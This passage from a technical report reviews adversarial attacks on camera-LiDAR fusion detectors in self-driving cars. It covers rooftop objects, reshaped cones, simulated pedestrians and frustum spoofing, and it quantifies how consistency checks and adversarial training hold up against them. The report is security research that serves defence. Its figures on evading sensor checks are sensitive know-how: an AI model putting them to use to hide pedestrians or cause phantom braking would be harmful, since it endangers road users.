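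| Sensor | Frames with the car detected, no attack | Frames with the car detected, under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 99% | 7% |
| LiDAR | 97% | 4% |
| Radar | 100% | 0% |

The researchers used only two small adversarial objects, yet all three detectors missed the car in 90% of the 351 frames recorded during the attack. Each object's colours mainly affected the camera, its position the LiDAR, and its angle the radar. This makes the attack closer to a coordinated attack combined in one object than to Cao and colleagues' cone, whose shape had to fool both detectors. The result is still strong evidence that passive objects can defeat several sensors at once, at least when the attacker knows the detectors and chooses the location.

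### Which sensor's input does the damage?

Tu and colleagues tested which sensor made their rooftop object effective by attacking MMF, a detector that merges camera and LiDAR features. They used two datasets, KITTI and the larger XENITH, which a fleet of self-driving cars recorded in North American cities. In some runs, they optimised the object through only one sensor's branch of the network. They counted an attack as successful if the detector missed the car carrying the object or reported a car that did not exist.

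| Detector | How the researchers chose the object | Success on KITTI | Success on XENITH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fused | At random | 7.64% | 9.17% |
| Fused | Through the LiDAR branch | 10.11% | 15.33% |
| Fused | Through the image branch | 28.43% | 49.59% |
| Fused | Through both branches | 34.68% | 49.76% |
| LiDAR-only | Through LiDAR | 33.23% | 32.60% |

The image branch accounted for most of the attack's effect on both datasets. Optimising through LiDAR beat a random object by only 2.5 percentage points on KITTI and 6.2 on XENITH, compared with 20.8 and 40.4 for optimising through the image. On XENITH, adding the LiDAR branch to the image branch made almost no difference.

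Adding a camera made the detector less vulnerable to attacks through LiDAR alone, which succeeded about 33% of the time against the LiDAR-only detector on each dataset but only 10% to 15% of the time against the fused one. When the attacker could also use the image, the fused detector did slightly worse than the LiDAR-only detector on KITTI and much worse on XENITH.

In these experiments, Tu and colleagues stopped the gradient from passing through one branch but still put the object into both the image and the point cloud. Because they did not swap inputs, each result includes any effect the object had on the other sensor.

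The attacker could also adjust far more values for the camera than for the LiDAR. The mesh's 162 vertices had 486 coordinates, and its 320 triangles, each with a five-by-five grid of colours, had 24,000 colour values. Only the coordinates affect the LiDAR, which may explain part of the gap between the sensors.

In *Towards Universal Physical Attacks on Cascaded Camera-LiDAR 3D Object Detection Models*, Abdelfattah, Yuan and colleagues (2021) put a similar object on cars to attack Frustum PointNet, which searches only the space behind each rectangle it finds in the image. Average precision for cars fell from 0.836 to 0.227 at KITTI's medium difficulty level. In *Adversarial Attacks on Camera-LiDAR Models for 3D Car Detection*, the same researchers tested a plain grey sphere on the roof as a control. It lowered average precision from 0.851 to 0.515, more than half of the drop that the adversarial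 object caused in that experiment. They suggest that the detector's training data rarely included cars with anything on top.

The sphere hid only 5.45% of the cars normally detected by EPNet, which merges camera and LiDAR features. An object optimised through LiDAR hid 5.91%, one optimised through the image hid 48.64%, and one optimised through both hid 63.19%. Adversarial shape therefore hid few extra cars on its own, but added nearly 15 percentage points when combined with an adversarial texture. One would expect this from a detector that adds up evidence, because a small loss of LiDAR evidence matters most when the texture has already pulled the score close to the threshold.

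All three studies found images to be the weaker input, but newer results show that this depends on the detector. In *AdvMTO*, Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026) designed adversarial traffic cones for two fused detectors, limiting colour changes and moving the surface by no more than 10 centimetres. They built each cone from thousands of tiny coloured discs instead of a mesh, but simulated both sensors in much the same way. They then swapped the inputs using nuScenes data. The table gives the average score for the cone.

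| Input altered | BEVFusion | DeepInteraction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.443 | 0.543 |
| Image only | 0.372 | 0.049 |
| Point cloud only | 0.241 | 0.366 |
| Both | 0.180 | 0.017 |

Altering the point cloud lowered BEVFusion's score by almost three times as much as altering the image. DeepInteraction showed the opposite pattern, with nearly the same ratio. Zhu and colleagues also found that BEVFusion relies mainly on LiDAR. They changed one property of their adversarial objects at a time and attributed 81% of the model's sensitivity to LiDAR and 19% to the camera. Cheng and colleagues still greatly lowered BEVFusion's scores by attacking only the camera images.

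The type of attack may also matter. In Cui and colleagues' experiment, the attacker controlled every laser point on the cone. A rooftop object leaves the laser points on the car beneath it almost unchanged, which may help explain why LiDAR contributed so little in 2021. In simulated tests by Zhu and colleagues, a camera detector found only 1% of the cars carrying a printed rooftop object, while a separate LiDAR detector still found 51%.

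Cui and colleagues also showed that simplifying a simulation can make a joint attack appear less effective. BEVFusion combines the current LiDAR sweep with nine earlier ones, recorded while the car was in slightly different positions. The attack hid 82% of the cones that BEVFusion normally detected when the researchers simulated every sweep from its own position, but only 59% when they copied the current laser points into the earlier sweeps.

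### False cars far from the object

The rooftop object sometimes made Tu and colleagues' fused detector report nonexistent cars far from the object. Under the strongest attack, the detector reported at least one false car in 4.38% of trials on KITTI and 11.77% on XENITH, compared with 2.01% and 4.15% for random objects. These false detections come from how the detector projects image features into 3D.

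The software combines the sensors by matching LiDAR points with pixels and giving the points the image features found there. Suppose a laser beam passes just above the object, which is 10 metres away, and hits a wall 50 metres behind it. In the image, the point where the beam hits the wall is only a few pixels from the object's edge. If the software matches that point to a pixel on the object, it attaches the object's features to the wall, and the detector may report a car there. Tu and colleagues found that strong image features of this kind could dominate after fusion.

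One of the two causes they identify is that an image network computes the features at each pixel from a wide surrounding area. An adversarial object can therefore influence pixels outside its own outline, even when the sensors are perfectly aligned.

The other cause is timing. A camera takes a picture at one instant while a rotating LiDAR scans continuously, so the car moves slightly between the picture and many of the laser points. A car turning at 10 degrees per second rotates by half a degree in 50 milliseconds. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, that shifts a point near the centre of the image by about nine pixels, enough to match laser points from a distant wall to a nearby object in the image. Because these false detections are partly geometric errors, retraining the network corrects them less well than it corrects missed cars.

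### An object designed through text prompts

The joint attacks described above used white-box access, but Li and colleagues used only the boxes and scores that the detectors reported. They had a language model edit a simulated pedestrian. Edits guided by one detector's scores did little to fool the other detector. The researchers also gave the language model both detectors' scores.

| Scores that guided the edits | Missed by camera detector | Missed by fused detector | Missed by both |
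|---|---|---|---|
| Camera detector's | 78% | 23% | 20% |
| Fused detector's | 15% | 87% | 14% |
| Both detectors' | 68% | 96% | 64% |

Using both scores more than tripled the rate at which the detectors missed the same pedestrian, to 64% of trials. The fused detector missed the pedestrian in 96% of trials and the other detector in 68%, so both had to miss in at least 64%. Because the overlap was no larger than this minimum, the result does not show that the search found a special weakness that makes both detectors fail together. A car that accepted a report from either detector would have found the pedestrian in 36% of trials, which is better than either detector alone but far too low for safe driving.

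The search tested up to 100 pedestrians in each scene, showing each one to both detectors from four sides, which took up to 800 queries. After 200 queries, the success rate against both detectors together was 37%. A simpler search that always kept the best available edit reached 61% after 800 queries, so most of the success came from access to the detectors' scores, not from the language model's judgement. An outsider would find it hard to get those scores from a commercial car.

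Li and colleagues also used a point-cloud network to penalise shapes unlike real pedestrians. Removing this penalty raised the joint rate to 80% but tripled the distance between the generated shapes and the most similar real pedestrians. An attacker would therefore have to trade some success for a more natural shape.

The fused detector used both images and LiDAR, and the researchers did not test a LiDAR-only detector, so they can't tell how much of the 96% came through each sensor or whether LiDAR perception failed. They also did not make physical versions of the generated pedestrians, which would have to reproduce the body shape and clothing closely enough to fool real sensors.

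### How well the objects work on other detectors

Researchers have tested joint attacks on detectors and datasets that they did not use to design the object. The toy car that Cao and colleagues reshaped to fool one pairing of detectors fooled the other pairings about 75% of the time on average. Many of these pairings shared a camera or LiDAR detector, so the figure overstates how well the attack would work on a system whose detectors were both different. In the miniature test, Cao's team tried their printed cone on a pairing with an older LiDAR detector. Both detectors missed it at 14 of the 16 positions where that system had detected an ordinary cone.

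Attacks carried over less well in the rooftop experiments. The object that Tu and colleagues designed on KITTI succeeded in 16.88% of trials on XENITH, and the one designed on XENITH succeeded in 18.22% on KITTI. Both did about twice as well as random objects, but the KITTI object succeeded about a third as often on XENITH as the object designed there. Tu and colleagues suggest that differences in image resolution and hardware reduced the effect.

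Li and colleagues' simulated pedestrians transferred much better. The researchers had used YOLOv10x as the camera detector and MambaFusion as the fused detector. When DINO replaced YOLOv10x, it missed the pedestrians in 57.6% of trials, and when BEVFusion replaced MambaFusion, it missed them in 98.7%. On the KITTI dataset, YOLOv10x missed them in 62.6% of trials and MambaFusion in 90.8%.

Those rates may overstate the effect of the adversarial edits. MambaFusion missed unedited computer-generated pedestrians in 20% of trials, and the paper gives no matching figure for BEVFusion or for KITTI. If BEVFusion also misses them often, some of the 98.7% would not be due to the attack. Testing an unedited computer-generated pedestrian on each new detector would have settled this.

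Cao and colleagues left open whether their shape-only method would work on detectors that merge learned features. Cui and colleagues tested a version of it in simulation, counting only cones that the detector normally found. It hid the cone from DeepInteraction in 72.5% of cases but from BEVFusion in only 3.0%. These results may underestimate how well the original method works, because Cui and colleagues designed one shape for all scenes, while Cao and colleagues tailored the shape to each scene.

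A fused system that withstands one joint attack may still fail against another, as BEVFusion did. Cui and colleagues' own method, which changed both the cone's shape and its colour, hid it from BEVFusion in 80.7% of cases and from DeepInteraction in all of them. They designed a separate cone for each detector, with full access to its internals, so an object's success against one fused system is weak evidence that it would fool another.

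## Can the car expose an attack by comparing its sensors?

Comparing sensors can expose an attack that affects only one of them, as long as the car runs a separate detector for each. It can't expose a joint attack such as the reshaped traffic cone, because two detectors that miss the same object agree. Khan et al. and Zhou et al. both recommend checking sensors for consistency. The main practical difficulty is that cameras and LiDAR often disagree about real objects when nobody is attacking the car.

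### Matching boxes in the image

The simplest check starts with two finished lists of detections. The software projects each LiDAR box into the camera image, where a point $X$ metres to the side and $Z$ metres ahead lands at horizontal pixel

$$u = u_0 + \frac{fX}{Z}$$

Here $u_0$ is the centre of the image and $f$ is the focal length in pixels. Vertical positions work the same way. The software draws the smallest rectangle around the projected corners and looks for a camera box that overlaps it enough, for example with an IoU above 0.5. If it finds none, either the camera detector missed a real object or the LiDAR detector reported a false one.

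| Attack | Detectors | Does the check find a mismatch? |
|---|---|---|
| Patch hides a van from the camera | Separate | Yes, a LiDAR box has no camera box |
| Mirror creates a phantom for the LiDAR | Separate | Yes, a LiDAR box has no camera box |
| Patch hides a van | One fused detector | No, there is only one list |
| Object shaped to fool both sensors | Separate | No, both detectors miss it |
| False LiDAR points line up with a real car | Separate | Usually not, the boxes overlap in the image |

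The patch and the mirror produce the same mismatch, but the car should brake for the van and ignore the phantom. Detecting a conflict is therefore easier than resolving it. A company that uses a fused detector could run two separate detectors alongside it just for this check, though this would take extra computing.

### Comparing distances instead of boxes

Another approach compares the sensors' measurements directly. *Detecting and Identifying Optical Signal Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that does this with one LiDAR and two cameras. The system computes a disparity for each pixel from the two images, then converts the LiDAR distances into disparities for the same view. A pixel is inconsistent if the two values differ by more than 3 pixels and by more than 5%. The system raises an alarm if the share of inconsistent pixels exceeds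 a threshold.

The test used 1,000 sets of KITTI data and added either a large patch of glare to the images or a block of false points to the point cloud. With the threshold set to give false alarms on 1% of normal data, the check detected 99.89% of attacks. Matching objects between a camera detector and a LiDAR detector caught only 65.32%, largely because many simulated attacks damaged parts of the view with no important object.

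These attacks were crude, and the glare covered much of the image. A printed patch that hides a van could pass the distance check, because the van's surface is still where both sensors measure it. Matching the two sensors' boxes would catch that patch, so the two checks complement each other. The 99.89% figure is weak evidence about adversarial patches.

A false alarm rate of 1% is also far too high for driving, because at ten comparisons per second it would average one false alarm every ten seconds. Zhang and colleagues still detected 99.46% of attacks with a threshold that no normal sample exceeded, but 1,000 samples are too few to show how the check would perform over months of driving.

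### How often the sensors disagree without an attack

*Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) measured how often camera and LiDAR detectors disagree when there is no attack. The study ran a camera-only detector, StreamPETR, and a LiDAR-only detector, TransFusion-L, on the same nuScenes scenes and recorded which of them found each of 187,544 labelled objects.

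| Objects | Found by both | Camera only | LiDAR only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 37.8% | 8.6% | 22.4% | 31.2% |
| Cars | 52.1% | 5.3% | 19.6% | 23.0% |
| Pedestrians | 28.4% | 13.7% | 20.8% | 37.1% |
| Traffic cones | 30.2% | 16.8% | 14.3% | 38.7% |
| Within 10 metres | 70.9% | 10.4% | 13.5% | 5.2% |
| 10 to 30 metres | 46.2% | 11.3% | 22.8% | 19.7% |
| Beyond 50 metres | 19.1% | 3.8% | 18.8% | 58.3% |

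Of the labelled objects in the data, 31% were found by exactly one detector. Each moment contains an average of about 31 labelled objects, so a simple check that flagged these disagreements would flag around ten objects each time it ran.

Much of the disagreement comes from object size. Traffic cones return few laser points, so they are detected by the camera alone nearly six times as often as trucks are. Camera-only detections are most common between 10 and 30 metres, where laser points are already sparse but the image still shows small objects clearly. LiDAR has a larger advantage behind the car than in front, probably because the rear camera in nuScenes has a wider-angle lens.

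The study probably overstates how often a check in the image would find a mismatch. It compared boxes on the ground plane, so a camera detection at the wrong distance could count as a miss even if it lined up in the image. But it counted only real objects, and false detections would add more mismatches. It also did not separate the results by weather or lighting. *Seeing is Deceiving* gives the example of a dark road, where a simple check might discard a real obstacle because only the LiDAR can see it.

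Engineers could limit the check to objects that both sensors should detect. The easiest case Cao, Jaber and colleagues describe is a car within 30 metres that returns at least 50 laser points. Even among these cars, only 89% were found by both detectors.

An attack can also look like one of these ordinary failures. A patch that makes the camera miss a pedestrian leaves only the LiDAR detection, and a fifth of the pedestrians in the data are already detected by LiDAR alone. If engineers design the check to allow this mismatch, it will also allow the attack.

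### An invented example of false alarms

Suppose engineers improve the check until it raises a false alarm for only one in 1,000 ordinary objects and catches 95% of attacks. Suppose also that one in a million objects the car meets is part of an attack. All three numbers are invented, and the true rate of attacks is unknown. The probability that an alarm is due to an attack is then

$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{0.95 \times 10^{-6}}{0.95 \times 10^{-6} + 0.001 \times (1-10^{-6})} \approx 0.00095$$

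Out of ten million objects, ten would be attacks, and the check would catch nine or ten of them. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms, more than 1,000 for each attack it caught. A car that encountered 500 objects an hour would have a false alarm about every two hours. For even half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million.

Many of these false alarms would still be useful because they would reveal that one detector had missed a real object. The check is therefore more valuable as a warning that perception is unreliable than as proof of an attack, and the car should respond in a way that it can repeat often without causing problems.

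### False evidence that agrees with the image

The frustum attack passes a box-matching check by altering only the LiDAR data. Its name comes from the wedge of space that projects onto one rectangle in the image. If a point moves to $k$ times its original distance along the same line of sight from the camera, its sideways offset $X$ and its depth $Z$ both grow by a factor of $k$, so the ratio $X/Z$ stays the same and the point lands on the same pixel. False laser points in front of or behind a real car can therefore match the camera's view of that car.

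Using both camera and LiDAR helps against an attacker who ignores one of them. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021; presented at USENIX Security 2022) first tested attacks that added false LiDAR points without regard to the camera image. These attacks succeeded less than about 5% of the time against three of the four detectors that combine the two sensors, tested on KITTI. The exception was EPNet, which already produced many false detections without an attack.

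The frustum attack was far more successful. The researchers simulated more than 75 million versions of it against three LiDAR-only detectors and the same four fused ones. For nearly every target vehicle 15 to 40 metres away, at least one version created a false object. In one example, 20 false points misled a fused detector about the position of a car that had returned 238 real points. At 35 metres, some version of the attack could hide about half of the vehicles from every detector except EPNet. These are best-case figures for the attacker, who would not know in advance which version would work. However, the attack required no knowledge of the detector.

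The physical evidence is much narrower. The researchers used a laser to add false points to a real LiDAR's data and move them steadily nearer and farther, but both the laser and the LiDAR stayed still. They tested the effect on driving with Apollo, the eighth system in the study, by altering data recorded in a simulator and then replaying Apollo's commands, and found that Apollo braked for a false object.

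The attack depends on a single camera being unable to measure distance, but an object's projected box should still shrink as the object moves away. If a box of fixed size moves from 25 to 32 metres along the line of sight, the IoU between its new and original projections in the image falls to about $(25/32)^2 = 0.61$, which would still pass a threshold of 0.5. It would fail at 40 metres, where the IoU is about 0.39.

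*Assured Autonomy with Neuro-Symbolic Perception* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) reports shifts of more than 40 metres with an IoU above 0.9. A shift that large presumably requires a false box bigger than the real one, so checking whether the object's size is plausible might help expose the attack.

Two cameras could also help by measuring the distance to the real car. But Zhang and colleagues' check calculates the share of inconsistent pixels across the whole view, which a few dozen false points among thousands of real ones would barely change. The software would need to compare distances separately for each object.

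Hallyburton and Pajic propose comparing how objects relate to one another in the camera and LiDAR data. In their main example, an AI model lists relationships from the camera image, such as which vehicle is in front of another. Simple geometric rules produce a similar list from the LiDAR boxes. When an attack moved a van in the LiDAR data, the van's relationship to a nearby truck no longer matched the image. This is a promising way to get some depth information from one camera, but the paper contains only case studies, without detection or false alarm rates.

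### A phantom in both data streams

In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) tested a coordinated attack that adds the same false object to both the camera image and the LiDAR point cloud. They added a car to 200 KITTI scenes and a pedestrian to another 200. The perception model detected the false object in 85.5% of the scenes (88% for cars and 83% for pedestrians). Among the false objects it detected, the average score was 0.75 for cars and 0.56 for pedestrians.

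Khan and Hasan only simulated the attack, by editing the recorded data. A real attacker would have to send false signals to both sensors and keep the signals aligned as the car moved, which Khan and Hasan leave to future work.

Their result also doesn't show that the agreement between the sensors mattered. They describe the model as a fused detector built on PointPillars, which normally uses only LiDAR. They give no results for the false points alone or the false picture alone. They copied the shapes of real cars and pedestrians, so a LiDAR-only detector might have reported most of the false objects anyway. The logic of the attack is still sound, because a check that looks only for disagreement can't reject two false signals that agree. *Security by Design Issues in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) makes the more general point that an attacker who knows how sensor measurements relate can often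 get past a check that compares them.

### Checking occlusion, shadows and motion

Other checks use facts about the scene that an attacker may forget to fake. For example, if a LiDAR detector reports a car but many laser points lie behind it on the same lines of sight, the car is probably not real. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) describes a spoofing attack with an average success rate of 80%, and a detector called SVF that reduces that rate to 2.3% by using the LiDAR's front view.

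The frustum attack largely defeated this approach because it placed false points where a real car already blocked the view. Hallyburton and colleagues found that 90.3% of their attacks still worked against SVF. Between 92.3% and 100%, depending on the detector, still worked against CARLO, a separate check that looks for points behind an object.

Because CARLO can delete detections, they could also use it to hide real objects. By adding false points behind a real car, they made it look as though laser pulses had passed through the car, so CARLO rejected it. In simulation, this removed more than 40% of targets 50 metres away under the most favourable conditions for the attacker.

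*Shadow-Catcher* (2020) examines the shadow behind each detected object to decide whether a solid object could have cast it. When Hallyburton and colleagues rebuilt this defence, it missed more than half of the frustum attacks on every fused detector they tried and rejected at least 64% of the real objects. They say the original test gave better results partly because it used hand-labelled boxes, which are more accurate than those a car's detector produces.

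*Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Hau and Demetriou, 2022) instead looks for shadows that don't match any detected object. It reports high accuracy in matching shadows to obstacles. This could help against joint attacks, because a traffic cone that fools both detectors still blocks laser pulses and so leaves a shadow. However, the mirror sheet in Shadow Hack also leaves an empty patch in the LiDAR data, so the check might report an obstacle on a clear road.

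Real objects also move continuously. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) proposes a check for false objects that appear close in front of the car. *ADoPT* (2023) compares clusters of LiDAR points with those in earlier frames and identified 97.2% of fake cars in one test. Comparing frames could also expose some camera attacks. Cheng and colleagues' road patch worked only at short range, so a pedestrian the car had tracked for several seconds might suddenly vanish with nothing blocking the view.

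An attacker can avoid sudden changes by moving the false object gradually. Hallyburton and colleagues tested this in simulation against a tracker that rejected unlikely jumps. The tracker accepted eight of ten false detections and, within two seconds, predicted a collision with a car that was not approaching. Engineers can't require every object to have a long tracking history, because a child who steps out from behind a parked van has none.

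### Adding another sensor

A third measurement can help determine which of two conflicting sensors is wrong. Zhang and colleagues used one LiDAR and three cameras, pairing a reference camera with each of the other two to measure distance. If the two pairs agreed with each other but not with the LiDAR, the LiDAR was probably the compromised sensor. When one sensor was under attack, the method correctly identified it 98.15% of the time at its best setting. The method needs most of the sensors to be sound, and it can identify at most two compromised sensors out of five.

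It is harder for one trick to fool several kinds of sensors. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, researchers added a thermal camera to a test car. The camera showed no warm object where the LiDAR reported a phantom, and it showed a mirror on the road as a cool rectangle. The researchers gave example images but no detection rates, and they noted that thermal cameras have low resolution and work less well when objects and the road are at similar temperatures. Radar is more common on cars than thermal cameras, but adding it does not rule out an attack, because Zhu and colleagues hid a car from the camera, LiDAR and radar in a road test.

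### What the car should do when sensors disagree

A car could accept a detection only if both sensors confirm it. In Cao, Jaber and colleagues' data, that rule would cut the share of real objects found from 68.8% to 37.8%. It would also let an attacker hide a pedestrian by fooling only one sensor. Accepting a detection from either sensor avoids this, but then a phantom object detected by one sensor can make the car brake.

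Phantom braking can cause a crash. In simulations in *Seeing is Deceiving*, another vehicle hit the car from behind after the car stopped for a phantom. In a road test at 8 kilometres per hour, the researchers' car also stopped for a phantom that the software labelled only as "unknown".

Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, measured the effects of both kinds of error in a driving simulator. They inserted the errors directly into the LiDAR detector's output, so their results don't show how easily an attacker could cause the errors. A phantom triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of motorway runs. When the vehicle ahead disappeared from the detector's output for more than 0.4 seconds, the car crashed in 27.3% of runs.

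They then required an object to appear in three consecutive frames before the car could brake hard, which reduced false emergency braking by 63.7%. Most of the phantoms that had caused false braking lasted less than 0.3 seconds, so an attacker who could sustain one longer would probably defeat this rule. The rule also delays braking for real objects. At ten frames per second, the third frame arrives 0.2 seconds after the first, and a car at 108 kilometres per hour travels 6 metres in that time.

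Slowing down when detections became unstable worked better against missed objects. It reduced the motorway crash rate from 27.3% to 9.4% and increased average travel time by 6.8%. Ganiuly and colleagues did not test conflicts between a camera and a LiDAR, but slowing down would suit those too, because the car doesn't need to know which sensor is right.

A car can stop in a shorter distance if it slows gently while gathering more evidence. Suppose it is travelling at 50 kilometres per hour and gathers evidence for one second before braking at 6 metres per second squared. It needs about 30 metres to stop if it keeps its speed during that second, but about 25 metres if it slows at 2 metres per second squared. If the object turns out to be false, the car has lost only about 7 kilometres per hour, and a driver behind has had more time to react than in an emergency stop.

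An attacker could exploit this response too. Making two sensors disagree is easier than fooling both, so a patch that no longer hides a pedestrian could still slow every car that passes it. Slowing traffic is much better than hitting someone, but if cars always stopped completely, anyone with a working patch could block a road. Repeated false alarms could also tempt the operator to make the check less sensitive, which would help an attacker who later wanted to hide something.

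## Can detectors be built or trained to resist?

Engineers can train a fused detector to resist a known kind of attack, sometimes with little loss of accuracy. It is much less clear whether that protection extends to attacks they did not train on. A resistant detector would still report a pedestrian during an attack, while a consistency check only warns the car that something is wrong. Newer models still need this protection, since Li and colleagues degraded a current fused detector's performance with a single simulated object in November 2026.

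### Training on attacks

Adversarial training alters each training example to make the detector's error as large as possible, then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error on the altered version. For a fused detector $f$ with weights $\theta$, image $x_I$ and point cloud $x_L$, the goal is

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta_I,\,\delta_L} L\big(f_\theta(x_I+\delta_I,\; x_L+\delta_L),\, y\big)\Big]$$

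where $y$ is the set of correct boxes, $L$ measures the error and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training data. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem and the outer minimisation is the defender's.

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because it has to compute new attacks whenever the network's weights change. If an attack takes ten gradient steps, each training step needs about eleven passes through the network instead of one.

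A second sensor makes adversarial training harder. The attacker can alter the image, the point cloud or both, so there are three cases to train on, and a third sensor would raise that to seven. Tu and colleagues add that the perturbations can interact in the fusion layer. In the simplified score from earlier, suppose the LiDAR evidence is +1.2, the camera evidence is +0.8 and the bias is −1.0. Lowering either sensor's evidence by 0.7 leaves a score of 0.57, above the threshold of 0.5. Lowering both gives 0.40, and the detector misses the pedestrian. Training only on the two separate attacks would leave out this combined failure.

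Training a detector against physical adversarial objects takes extra computation because both sensors must be simulated at every step. Tu and colleagues found that designing a new object for each training step took too much computation, so they kept one object throughout and updated it five times for every update to the detector.

### Missed cars and false cars

They tested this on the XENITH dataset with MMF, the fused detector they had attacked with a rooftop object. They also tried cleaning up the image data with JPEG compression and feature denoising. JPEG compression discards fine detail before the detector runs. Feature denoising adds layers inside the image network that average each feature with similar features elsewhere in the image.

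| Defence | Cars hidden | Trials with a false car | Either error | Average precision, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.15% | 11.77% | 49.76% | 0.846 |
| JPEG compression | 43.19% | 9.45% | 49.60% | 0.845 |
| Adversarial training with feature denoising | 3.57% | 7.53% | 10.82% | 0.840 |

Adversarial training accounted for most of the reduction in hidden cars, cutting their share to 7.83% even without denoising. JPEG compression barely helped, probably because an object that has to fool the detector from many distances and angles can't depend on the fine detail that compression removes.

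The full defence reduced hidden cars by 92% but false cars by only 36%. The attack still hid 3.57% of cars, less than the 5.06% that a random object hid from the undefended detector. False cars remained nearly twice as common as with a random object.

Many of the false cars come from the mismatches described earlier between laser points and pixels. Training changes how the network interprets image features, but not which points receive them. Tu and colleagues suggest that the matching should account for 3D geometry, the surrounding scene and when the LiDAR recorded each point.

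They don't say whether they designed a new object against each defended detector. If they reused an object that had fooled the original detector, 3.57% would be too optimistic. They warn that adversarial training is specific to the attack used in it and may not generalise.

### Hardening one sensor can weaken the other

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, got much worse results from the same basic method. They built two fused versions of YOLOv4, which draws 2D boxes on the image, and converted the point cloud into a depth image to match the camera's format. One version joins the two inputs at the first layer. The other computes features from each input separately and then joins them. The researchers call this late fusion, but in this report's terms it is feature-level fusion.

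Fusion helped before any adversarial training. The version that combines its inputs first had an mAP of 0.361 on Waymo's public driving data, compared with 0.322 for the camera alone and 0.238 for LiDAR alone, and both fused versions usually withstood attacks on one sensor better than a single-sensor detector did. *Sensor Adversarial Traits* (2021), however, found that the second sensor in a different fused model gave only limited protection against image attacks. Experiments with other fusion layers and training objectives suggested that the weakness was not specific to that model.

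Wang, Wu and colleagues then trained on attacks that could change every pixel slightly. The first version's mAP on normal data fell from 0.361 to 0.200. It also became less resistant to image attacks, even though it had trained on them, except when the attacks were so strong that every model failed. Its resistance to LiDAR attacks dropped sharply. Training on LiDAR attacks usually reduced resistance to image attacks too, though by less.

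The researchers think the detector overfitted to an unrealistically powerful attacker and became too cautious. In one example, it drew a box far larger than the car. A box that contains the car but is 1.5 times its width and height has an IoU of only 0.44. The training probably made the detector more vulnerable to LiDAR attacks for a different reason. A network that trains on unreliable images can reduce its error by relying more on LiDAR, which makes a later attack on LiDAR more harmful.

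Adversarial training lowered performance on normal data less when the training attacks were restricted to the area around cars. On KITTI, the first version's score on normal data fell from 0.478 to 0.411 after training on whole-image attacks, but only to 0.441 after training on the restricted ones.

In *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, Kim and Ghosh (2019) showed that ordinary training doesn't guarantee resistance to noise in one source, and proposed two training algorithms to provide it. Their experiments used random noise, not adversarial perturbations. Wang, Wu and colleagues later trained fused detectors on adversarial attacks against both sensors, but this improved results only slightly over no adversarial training. Against LiDAR attacks restricted to cars, the original detectors, without adversarial training, still did better than the jointly trained ones.

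These results conflict less with those of Tu and colleagues than they appear to. Tu and colleagues trained against one physically plausible object that appeared in both sensors' data, and the 2020 study also found that restricted attacks are better for training. But the 2020 study used a harder test, with an attacker who knew the defended model's weights and could calculate a new perturbation for every image. The rooftop result is good evidence that training can stop one particular type of object, but not that it can stop attacks in general.

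### Limiting what one sensor can do

Another approach is to build the detector to limit the damage that bad data from one sensor can do. The strictest version uses a separate detector for each sensor. Feature-level designs are meant to keep some of that protection without giving up the accuracy of fusion.

*Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (2022) adds a network that compares features from $k$ sensors to find one that is inconsistent with the rest. It outputs $k+1$ probabilities, one for each sensor having been perturbed and one for no perturbation. With only a camera and a LiDAR, there is no third sensor to show which one is wrong when they disagree, so the network has to recognise tampering from the features themselves.

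*Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (Ding, Kuang et al., 2026) separates information that both sensors can provide, such as an object's position and size, from information specific to one sensor. During training, one penalty pushes the shared camera and LiDAR features towards the same values, and another keeps them distinct from the sensor-specific features. The network could satisfy both penalties by outputting zeros, so training also requires it to detect objects from the shared features alone.

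The design then rebuilds the features into three branches, called experts: one for the camera, one for LiDAR and one for both. A small network, the router, assigns their weights:

$$F = w_C F_C + w_L F_L + w_{CL} F_{CL}, \qquad w_C + w_L + w_{CL} = 1$$

If the weights were fixed, a change of $\Delta$ in the camera branch alone would change the result by only $w_C\,\Delta$. Across many kinds of simulated corruption, the full design kept 81.7% of its normal mAP on average, compared with 77.4% for the BEVFusion detector it builds on. The gain was largest in severe cases. With the LiDAR reduced to a single beam, the full design reached an mAP of 0.228, while BEVFusion reached 0.113.

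An attacker would have two ways around this limit. The router calculates the weights from the same features the attacker alters, so a false image might raise $w_C$ as well as corrupt $F_C$. The LiDAR branch also uses camera features to fill gaps in its data, so the image influences every branch.

Other designs leave a trained detector alone and add a repair step. Thai and colleagues put theirs before fusion. For camera features $C$, the repaired version is

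$$C' = C + \gamma\, R(C)$$

where $R$ is a small network and $\gamma$ is a set of learned scaling factors. These start at zero, so the detector initially behaves exactly as it did before. With a similar repair for LiDAR, average precision for cars across 20 types of corruption rose from 0.737 to 0.770, while precision on normal data hardly changed. In simulated snow, it rose from 0.346 to 0.547. The method can't replace a sensor that has stopped working, and accuracy fell slightly when all LiDAR data disappeared.

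In *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection*, Dong, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) repair the merged map instead. One part of their module predicts how reliable each cell of the map is, and another restores features where reliability is low. Adding the module to BEVFusion raised mAP from 0.588 to 0.632 in simulated low light and increased running time by 8.1%.

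The reliability map would probably be a poor guide to camera attacks. Its training target for each cell is

$$T = \frac{\text{LiDAR points after corruption}}{\text{LiDAR points before corruption}}$$

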